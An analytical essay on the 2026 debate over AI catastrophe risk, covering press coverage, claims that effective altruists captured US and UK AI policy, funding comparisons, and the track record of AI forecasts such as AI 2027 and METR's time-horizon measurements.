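In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, the technology and telecoms journalist Karl Bode (2026) argues that the press disgraced itself by passing on an unsubstantiated claim from young men unqualified to make it. He says Coxon warned that software would gain "full human-level awareness". The argument for catastrophe doesn't depend on awareness, since a system could pursue a harmful aim without it. The passages of Coxon's posts that the press quoted at length are about hacking and power.

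Bode is more convincing about what the coverage left out. He accepts that criminals could use AI agents to attack power grids or develop biological weapons, and that automated hacking has become frighteningly fast. He also expects companies to use AI to deny people health care and weaken organised labour. But he thinks American regulators no longer function, and reporters frightened of rogue software hardly mentioned corruption or deregulation. These problems matter even if everything Coxon said is true, because any law that slowed the companies down would need a regulator able to enforce it.

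In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball asks why anyone believed Coxon and Hubinger. He points out that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others had been saying the same things for years. He thinks the press assumed that the people who make a technology know best what it will do. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's 10% was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only reply, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball blames the AI industry, which he says has spent years cultivating the myth of geniuses whose creations nobody else can understand.

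The history doesn't support his claim that the industry imposed the story, because Yudkowsky was telling it before any of today's leading AI companies existed. His point about expertise is much stronger. People who train a language model learn what it can do and how often it misbehaves, but any estimate of the chance of extinction also depends on things training doesn't teach them, such as how governments will respond, how quickly factories and armies will adopt AI, and how a war between people and machines would go. A good interviewer would have asked Hinton how he arrived at his answer.

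Bode's complaint that doomsday stories obscure more ordinary harms is a version of the distraction argument. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested a prediction that follows from it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Some participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read headlines about harms it already does, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about its benefits. Everyone then answered questions about how much various dangers worried them.

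Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were also much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction to begin with. The experiments were large enough to make this a meaningful result. Two groups of 1,000 people would be enough to detect a difference of

4 ÷ √1,000 ≈ 0.13

standard deviations about 80% of the time, which is a small effect by the usual standards of psychology. So a single set of headlines is unlikely to cause much distraction.

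The survey participants read a few headlines and answered straight away, though, which is very different from living through weeks of coverage. They could also worry about as many things as they liked, whereas newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time. To test for distraction in either, someone would have to count articles and hearings before and after September 2026.

The polls taken after the resignation are consistent with the experiments, though they are limited evidence. At the end of September, after three weeks of stories about AI that might kill everyone, a Quinnipiac poll found that 52% of Americans worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents doing so on their own.

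## Whether the community has captured AI policy

Most Americans tell pollsters they want stricter rules for AI, but a small number of officials, advisers and donors decide which rules they get. Critics say effective altruists (EAs) and others who fear AI catastrophe have captured those officials. Other critics now say the same of technology investors.

### What would count as capture

Capture is narrower than ordinary political influence. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss reserved the term for cases in which an industry deliberately and repeatedly turns policy away from the public interest and towards its own. Also in the book, the law professor James Kwak described a subtler kind, cultural capture, in which officials adopt a group's outlook because they admire its members or mix with them socially. Kwak's version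 fits the complaint about EAs better, because few EAs would profit financially from the rules they want.

Four signs would help to distinguish capture from ordinary advocacy.

1. The group can reach officials whom its opponents can't.
2. A single funder pays the staff who advise on policy or draft it.
3. Officials shut out experts who disagree.
4. Decisions follow the group's wishes against the evidence.

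The most important question is whether decisions go against the evidence, because a well-connected group may still give good advice. This is also the hardest question to answer, since the two sides disagree about what the evidence on AI shows. But if the group has captured the government, it should keep getting what it wants even when other powerful interests object, and anyone can look up how often that has happened.

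### Fellows in Congress

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) noted how well placed they were. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation each had a fellow working on AI or a related issue. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license AI developers, also had such a fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI.

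The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that trains people with technical skills and helps them find one- or two-year posts. A 1970 law lets non-profits pay such staff. Open Philanthropy had earlier run a similar fellowship, with a first class of 15 people working on AI or biosecurity. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Horizon started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy and received another $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation.

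Horizon's current funders are harder to identify. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, lists $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust in 2024 and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both are donor-advised funds, which give money in their own name on the advice of donors they don't have to identify. The filings therefore can't show whether Horizon has found new supporters or its old ones are now giving through these funds.

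Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, says fellows have a conflict of interest when they work on policies that matter to their funder. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that it takes no policy positions and that the host office directs each fellow's work. It also says it doesn't screen applicants for ideology. Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, and some fellows have published essays attacking apocalyptic arguments about AI.

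In 2023, a single couple's money did pay for staff in influential offices, but the access was less unusual than the funding. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress since 1973, and union leaders and the algorithmic-bias researcher Deborah Raji spoke alongside technology executives at Schumer's AI forums.

The fellows' employers also produced little that people who fear an AI catastrophe would welcome. In May 2024 Schumer and his three allies published a plan that asked for at least $32 billion a year for AI research and left binding rules to committees, but no major law followed. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. The Senate added it to its annual defence bill, but Congress dropped it from the final version. Banks's office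 would not tell the Washington Examiner whether the fellow had worked on it.

A fellow who drafts nothing can still affect which dangers an office hears about. Researchers could measure that by comparing the hearings and questions of members who hosted a fellow with those of similar members who applied for one but didn't get one.

### RAND, Georgetown and the Biden White House

In December 2023 Politico reported that staff at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that has advised the American government since the 1940s, had helped to write President Biden's executive order on AI, signed that October. Section 4 of the order required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, and its senior information scientist, Jeff Alstott, were well-known effective altruists who had both worked in Biden's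 White House. Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023.

A VentureBeat reporter read this the day after she published a story about protecting AI models from theft that relied on a RAND report. She then found that all five of the report's authors had strong connections to EA, and that Open Philanthropy had helped pay for the report. One of them, Sella Nevo, told her this was no surprise, because until recently EAs were among the few people working on the subject. He also thought Politico had written about RAND in a "conspiratorial tone", and said that advising policymakers "is literally what we do". RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, made much the same point in DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023).

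Senator Ted Cruz pressed the charge in a letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). He cited Politico's finding that RAND had supplied "substantial" written drafts, and added that the order contained all six recommendations Alstott had made to Congress in September 2023. But in July the leading AI companies had already promised the White House outside testing and better protection of their models, so the order was probably already going to include some of Alstott's recommendations before he made them. Cruz also wrongly called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI. Its money came from Moskovitz and Tuna, who had invested in Anthropic.

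RAND still influenced policy. Matheny told colleagues in October 2023 that its analyses had informed the coming executive order and new limits on chip exports.

Some of the same people had been in government before. Matheny founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, almost all its funding. He then joined the White House and hired a CSET colleague, Ben Buchanan, to work on AI policy. Buchanan helped design the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which Anthropic later urged President Trump to keep. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes the arrangement using government records. The records show that the government repaid Georgetown for Buchanan's salary every month, so taxpayers, not Moskovitz,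 paid him. Buchanan says he obeyed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

Arrangements like these are common in Washington. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) criticizes Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, for indirectly paying staff in Biden's science office while Schmidt was investing heavily in AI. According to the Daily Herald, a group of technology investors and executives helped draft the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app, and then started preparing an executive order. These examples don't make RAND's role harmless, but helping to draft policy is too common to be a sign of capture on its own.

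EAs had excellent access to Biden's White House, but so did other groups. Only one of the eight principles in Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was about safety and security. Others covered workers, civil rights and privacy, the subjects that critics accuse EAs of crowding out. The safety rules were also mild, since companies had to report their tests but could release a model whatever the results. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

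The order had led to a US AI Safety Institute, housed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who has estimated a roughly 50% chance of catastrophe once AI reaches human level. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* presents the institute as proof of that infiltration. But members of Congress from both parties were already suspicious of the field. In a letter summarised in COSSA's *Congressional Leaders Seek Clarity and Commitment in NIST AI Safety Research Funding*, they complained that the field's findings were self-referential and lacked rigorous critique. In 2025 the Trump administration removed "safety" from the institute's name.

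### Bletchley

Britain gave people who feared AI catastrophe more formal authority than America did. In June 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, put Ian Hogarth in charge of a £100 million taskforce to study the most powerful models. Hogarth, an investor, had recently written that the world must slow the race to "God-like AI". Matt Clifford, another investor, prepared the international summit held at Bletchley Park that November.

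*Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), a briefing by the campaign group The Citizens, objected to the business ties of Matt Clifford, a government adviser. Clifford was on leave from Entrepreneur First, a company that had recently raised £130 million from investors including two founders of DeepMind. Ian Hogarth also owned shares in AI companies, and the government said he would sell those in firms building AI models.

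More than 100 organisations wrote to Sunak two days before the summit. They complained that he had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, according to Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023). In the passage quoted by UNI Global Union, they called the summit a closed-door event that was too concerned with remote existential risks from systems built by the same companies that wanted to shape the rules. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, answered that nobody had yet done in-depth international work on frontier AI alone. AlgorithmWatch disputes this in *AI Safety Summit*, arguing that well-funded organisations with links to technology companies were already working almost entirely on frontier AI.

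Sunak's government invited a few of its critics to the summit, such as the AI Now Institute, but they did not set the agenda. Quartz reported that the summit produced a declaration on AI's most serious dangers, an international panel of experts, and an agreement with companies to test models before release. Hogarth's taskforce became the AI Safety Institute.

This case comes closest to capture, because people with a known view of the danger ran both the summit and the institute. In February 2025 the government renamed the body the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which is what the 100 organisations had feared. The institute is an excellent laboratory, but it has very little power. It can't stop a company from releasing a model, and companies submit their models for testing voluntarily. Three years after Bletchley, Britain still has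 no law on frontier AI.

### California's two bills

Safety advocates came much closer to a binding law in California. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them if a model caused a catastrophe.

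One of the bill's sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research group that had received about $9 million from Open Philanthropy. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded a company that sold AI safety tools. Opponents said the bill would bring that company customers, and Hendrycks announced that he would give up his shares. Wiener said he had consulted widely, and he accepted several amendments the industry asked for, including one that removed a planned new regulator.

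The legislature passed the bill by large majorities. Andreessen Horowitz and most of the big AI companies opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and other Democrats in Congress. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that a law aimed at expensive models would miss smaller ones used in dangerous settings.

Newsom then asked several academics for advice, including Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly argued that SB 1047 would damage the field. Their report fed into SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after his veto. The law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it bars them from punishing employees who warn about catastrophic risks. It does not include SB 1047's shutdown rule or compulsory audits.

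Advocates paid by EA donors helped write the first bill, which failed once richer opponents organised against it. One of those who had opposed it then helped shape the second, SB 53. That law may not last. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* explains that some federal proposals would override state laws written specifically for AI, and that a court would probably count SB 53 as such a law.

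### Paying for journalists

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays for reporters to spend time in established newsrooms. Much of its money comes from people who worry about AI. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* gives the example of a Tarbell fellow at NBC News who reported accusations that OpenAI was using legal tactics to silence critics. One of those critics, the Future of Life Institute, was a Tarbell donor, and NBC disclosed the connection.

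The dispute became angrier in May 2026, when John Nolte, a columnist at the right-wing site Breitbart, attacked a "left-wing tech organization" for paying the salaries of 80 journalists and described EA as a globalist scheme to control AI through scare tactics. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's director, says donors have no say over what fellows write. Tarbell says it chooses fellows for their journalism and their understanding of AI, whatever their opinions.

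NBC's disclosure let readers discount the story if they wanted to, which they can't do when people hide their EA connections. But donors can affect coverage without editing stories. If they pay for more reporters to cover AI's dangers, newspapers will probably publish more about those dangers, just as they would publish more about farming if someone paid for farming correspondents. Newsrooms could check whether the funding also makes stories less accurate or balanced by asking outsiders to rate AI stories without knowing which ones fellows had written. No one appears to have done this.

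### The administration turns on effective altruism

By 2026 the American government was attacking effective altruists by name, whatever influence they had had under Biden. The attacks began with a contract dispute in which the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's AI without restrictions, and Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Futrelle (2026) recalls in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, dismissed the company's outlook as "defective altruism". Anthropic's founders Dario and Daniela Amodei have never called themselves effective altruists, though many of the company's early staff and funders had ties to the movement.

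In the spring the administration briefly considered requiring companies to get a licence for their most powerful models. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May, and several AI companies planned to send executives to the ceremony. He rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after his adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note by the lobbying firm BGR. The version he signed privately on 2 June asks companies to voluntarily share models that have advanced hacking abilities. The White House said it was not overseeing all new models, because that would chill free speech and innovation (Fortune, 2026).

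Chip stocks fell in September after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown. On 14 September Trump wrote that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China. The same day he told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that "the robots will not be taking over". The Defense Department's "Americanism, not effective altruism" post showed Trump with a raised fist. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, and Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*).

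The attacks were organised. Gold's *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (2026) described an effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. A week later, Curi and Caputo's *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (2026) reported that the president's allies were trying to make Amodei the face of "doomerism". Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) points out that the China argument is useful because once officials treat America's lead in technology as a matter of national security, they can call any slowdown dangerous without discussing whether the technology itself is dangerous.

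Effective altruists also had little support on the left. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argues that Silicon Valley's elite took up the movement because it justified their wealth. *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (Jamil, 2026), a post in the newsletter of the philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired the movement, replies that donors following its methods have directed $1.4 billion to charities expected to save more than 340,000 lives. That is a fair defence of the movement's charity work, but it doesn't address what its members have done in Washington.

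The community has not captured the Trump administration, which has mocked it on social media. That hostility doesn't show whether the community captured policy under Biden, and it isn't evidence about the risks of AI. The administration attacked the people warning about those risks much more than it answered their arguments.

### The Accord, the July letter and Amodei's plan

On 29 September, fifteen days after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed an agreement about it with AI companies. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November. On 3 December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their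 internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

People inside the companies had asked for much more. On 28 July more than 1,100 AI company employees signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. In November Amodei proposed a law that would let the government block risky training. Developers would have to assess their models' risks and accept outside testing, with evaluators working inside the companies. They would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

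| | July letter | Amodei's plan | Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposed or agreed it | Over 1,100 AI company staff | Anthropic's chief executive | The White House and AI companies |
| Legal force | None yet; asks for an international effort | Would be binding | Voluntary |
| Outside checks | Tools to make slowing down possible | Testing, and evaluators inside companies | Auditors hired by the companies |
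| Slows development | Yes, if governments used the tools | Yes, by 60 to 90 days at certain points | Not directly |

The Accord gives safety advocates the audits they have wanted for years, which may find problems that a company would prefer to ignore. But a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one, as the accounting scandals of the early 2000s showed. And a president captured by people who want to slow AI is unlikely to have accepted an agreement that doesn't limit how fast it develops.

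Parts of Amodei's plan could shut out rivals, as Sacks charges, because a start-up may struggle to pay for evaluators. But the waiting period would mainly affect Anthropic and its closest competitors, because it applies only to a company that has just built a much stronger model. That would give the companies behind them time to catch up.

### Who spends more

The money behind AI safety is small compared with the industry's. The Open Philanthropy figures below include grants from Good Ventures.

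| Spending | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy to CSET | $97 million | 2019–2021 |
| Open Philanthropy to RAND | More than $15 million | 2023 |
| Good Ventures to Horizon | $11.8 million | 2023 |
| Federal lobbying by Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft | Nearly $69 million | 2022 |
| Political committee launched by Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | $100 million | 2025 |

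Later gifts to RAND include $6 million, according to Open Philanthropy, and $2.5 million recorded in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025). With these and Horizon's first $2.9 million, the total for the three organisations is about $135 million over seven years, or $19 million a year. The five technology companies spent more than three times that yearly average on lobbying in 2022.

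Neither figure measures spending on AI policy exactly. The companies also lobby about tax, privacy and competition, while CSET and RAND study many things besides catastrophe. A dollar may also buy more influence when spent on staff than on lobbyists. Open Philanthropy (2022) budgeted $2,869,940 for one year's group of technology fellows, a twenty-fourth of what the five companies spent on lobbying that year. If the group was the same size as the first class, that paid for about 15 people. A senator may well listen more closely to someone who works nearby than to a visiting lobbyist, so critics are right that the safety movement's influence in Congress could be greater than its budget suggests.

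Andreessen and Horowitz set up a political committee to defeat candidates who support AI laws they consider burdensome, the Daily Herald reported, and it had raised about $125 million by the end of 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation. Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each, according to federal disclosures. Because the money supporting regulation increasingly comes from an AI company too, the dispute is less clearly one between donors and industry.

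### Whether industry is the captor

Some of the administration's critics think the industry, rather than the AI safety community, has captured AI policy. The Revolving Door Project's *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026) notes that the president's council of science advisers, once full of researchers, now has one scientist among 13 appointees. Sacks, a venture capitalist, co-chairs it. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws after Republican leaders in Congress failed to override them. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Trump Administration Attempts to Bully States on Behalf of Big Tech* (2025) called this a favour to the industry, and many of the companies that wanted it had donated to Trump's inauguration or his White House ballroom.

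The same four signs support this charge more strongly than the one against EAs. Investors have access that safety advocates lack, and one helped stop an order hours before the president was due to sign it. Few independent scientists sit on the council that advises him. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concludes that accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible, still "rule the roost", although most of the country is sceptical of that approach. Several of the officials made their fortunes in the industry they now oversee, though no single funder pays them.

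Even so, it is too broad to say that "industry" captured AI policy. Executives from several leading AI companies had been ready to attend the signing that Sacks helped to stop, and by September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wanted development to slow down. The faction that got its way, which included investors and chipmakers, had the most to gain from fast development. That faction doesn't always win. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill.

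## Whether the community's forecasts have earned trust

Officials who take advice from people worried about AI can check some of those people's predictions. A good record would weaken the charge of groupthink, because people who only repeated a few leaders' fears to one another should forecast no better than anyone else.

Members of the community predict how fast AI will improve, and these forecasts can be checked against AI systems' test scores and the dates they were reached. Members also predict that very capable AI may kill or disempower humanity, which nobody can score yet. Being right about the pace of progress would not show that they are right about the danger, just as someone in 1910 might have correctly predicted how fast aeroplanes would get without knowing how often they would crash.

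Yudkowsky's early predictions went badly, but other members of the community have done better. Daniel Kokotajlo posted "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. In it he foresaw training runs costing $100 million, sweeping limits on chip exports and models that reason step by step. He also expected the internet to split into rival zones of censorship and propaganda, which hasn't happened in the way he described. People remember the essay because so much of it came true, and they have mostly forgotten the other forecasts of that year. A tournament avoids this selection effect because the organisers collect everyone's answers beforehand.

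### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. As the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* explains, the tournament brought together superforecasters and experts on the main threats to humanity. The 169 participants, split almost evenly between the two groups, went through four stages of forecasting and argument. The institute rewarded them both for accuracy and for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

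The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. For a disaster in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the experts' median was 12% and the superforecasters' was 2.13%. Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap between the groups, and the Institute's smaller experiment in 2023 had the same result.

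Neither the experts nor the superforecasters closely represent the community. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts therefore had closer ties to the community, but most were not obviously members. Even the experts' 3% estimate is far below the 25% median among the AI safety leaders who met in early 2026, though the leaders' estimates also included permanent loss of control.

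### What had happened by 2025

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of those 38 were about AI's scores on tests and its results in mathematics. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
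| Score on MMLU, exam questions from 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Progress surprised both groups. Even the experts gave one event only an 8.6% chance, but they were less wrong than the superforecasters on all four questions. The questions are not independent, because language models improved faster than people expected and this affected every answer. Counted as a single surprise, the results favour the experts' view of AI by a factor of between two and four. Treating the questions as independent and multiplying the ratios between the two columns would wrongly give a factor of about 65.

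Over all 38 questions, the experts' advantage disappeared. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. The results on green technology partly explain this. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. The experts were also less accurate than the superforecasters about how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air. People who expect technology to move fast will therefore seem better at forecasting AI than hydrogen.

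The participants who worried most about extinction were also no more accurate than the rest. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks, including those from AI. The accuracy scores covered all subjects, so the more worried forecasters may still have been more accurate about AI, as the averages in the table suggest. Individual forecasters also did no better than two simple rules, one that extended the current trend and one that assumed nothing would change.

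The tournament therefore gives no general reason to trust forecasters who are worried about AI over those who aren't, but it does give a reason to discount superforecasters' confidence that AI will develop slowly. Their excellent record came mostly from questions about politics and economics, where predicting little change is usually right.

### AI 2027 and its moving dates

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues on 3 April 2025, is the community's most famous forecast. In it, AI takes over coding at a leading company in early 2027 and develops into superintelligence by the end of that year. The scenario draws on trends, war games, experts' comments and Kokotajlo's experience at OpenAI.

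Many readers took the title of AI 2027 for a firm prediction. In November 2025 the authors added a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year, and that their median dates were somewhat later. These statements are compatible, because someone can think 2027 likelier than any other year and still put more than half the probability on the decades after it. But the authors chose a title that names one frightening year, which people are more likely to repeat than a probability distribution.

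The group behind the scenario, now called the AI Futures Project, has revised its dates several times. It forecasts two milestones. The first is an "automated coder", an AI so good at programming that its developer would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The second, which comes later, is a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI so good at research that the developer would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

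| Date of forecast | What the group expected |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Coding automation and then superintelligence during 2027, as the likeliest year |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was late 2029 |
| April 2026 | His median for an automated coder was mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | He gave a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the authors expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown |

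The dates moved back in December 2025 mainly because a new model assumed that AI would speed up research less before it could replace programmers. Two months later Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario with events. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, though most of the scenario's descriptive predictions were on schedule. At that pace, the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 would take

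33 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 51 months,

which puts superintelligence in mid-2029. In July 2026 they raised the figure to about 75%, which would mean late 2028. They graded their own work, but they chose a method of averaging that made it look worse. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75% in February.

By April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) was already moving its dates earlier again. Others were revising in the same direction. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisited her January prediction that AI would be able to finish 24-hour software tasks by the end of the year. In early March the best model was already at about 12 hours, up from five, and she thought her forecast was much too low.

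The August update changed little. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that they felt somewhat more confident because they had added evidence on how much AI was speeding up programmers and on AI companies' revenue.

Their confidence lasted less than three months, until METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Its staff had spent 11 weeks looking at Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), gives the main figures. Since October 2025, an index combining many test scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra speed.

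The AI Futures Project concluded that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, since

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7.

That was five months ahead of the original scenario. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) admit in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given such a large acceleration by November less than a 4% chance. They also give AI a 35% to 65% chance of beating top human experts at virtually every task before 2028.

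The calculation depends on two uncertain numbers, the speed-up and AI's share. When METR tried other assumptions about how hard the tests were, the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. With AI's share held at 80%, which METR called a guess, the result of 1.7 could therefore be anything from about 1.1 to 2.5. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers.

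Lifland and colleagues tried several ways of extending the trend, and most gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. Most of the methods used data from Anthropic, so an error in that data would affect all of those results. The team published in a hurry, warned of possible mistakes and was not certain why its earlier model had failed.

The community's forecasters do change their minds when evidence comes in, and not always towards more alarm, which would be hard for a group that was merely feeding its own fears. But they overestimated the pace of progress in 2025 and underestimated it in 2026. A government could reasonably conclude from their forecasts that very capable AI may arrive within a few years, but it shouldn't plan around a particular month.

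### What a 27-hour task measures

METR also produced the chart that many of these forecasts rely on. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured in human time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on half of the tasks that would take a person an hour, though it often needs only minutes to do them.

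From 2019 to 2025 the longest horizon doubled about every seven months, and METR (2026) got the same figure after revising its tasks in January. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and at that rate it would have reached roughly eight hours by November 2026. But *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Cotra's January guess of 24 hours, which she had abandoned as too low, now looks quite good, though the comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks.

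Statisticians have found METR's time horizon trend more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend, allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but one plausible kind of error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than progressing from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although the chart shows both as the same tenfold gain.

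Models do worse on tasks where answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Still, the newest models have gone in a year from "clearly below the bar" on this work to "borderline above the bar". At Epoch, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the organisation's standard for its employees on any task taken from its own work.

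The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the charts have misled people. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation of METR's trend with data from inside OpenAI and Google on real research tasks. The extrapolation implies that the best AI in September should have managed 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. That is 133 times his central estimate from OpenAI's data, about 12 minutes.

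Some of this gap comes from the 80% standard, since requiring a higher success rate makes the horizon much shorter. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of the research tasks that take people two to four hours. At METR's 50% standard, their horizon on real work would therefore be around two hours instead of 12 minutes, which is still roughly a tenth of 27 hours. Naam's objection is a serious one for people who read METR's chart as a forecast of when AI will replace office workers. It is weaker against the claim that AI is improving fast, because a few years ago OpenAI's researchers were not giving half-day tasks to AI at all.

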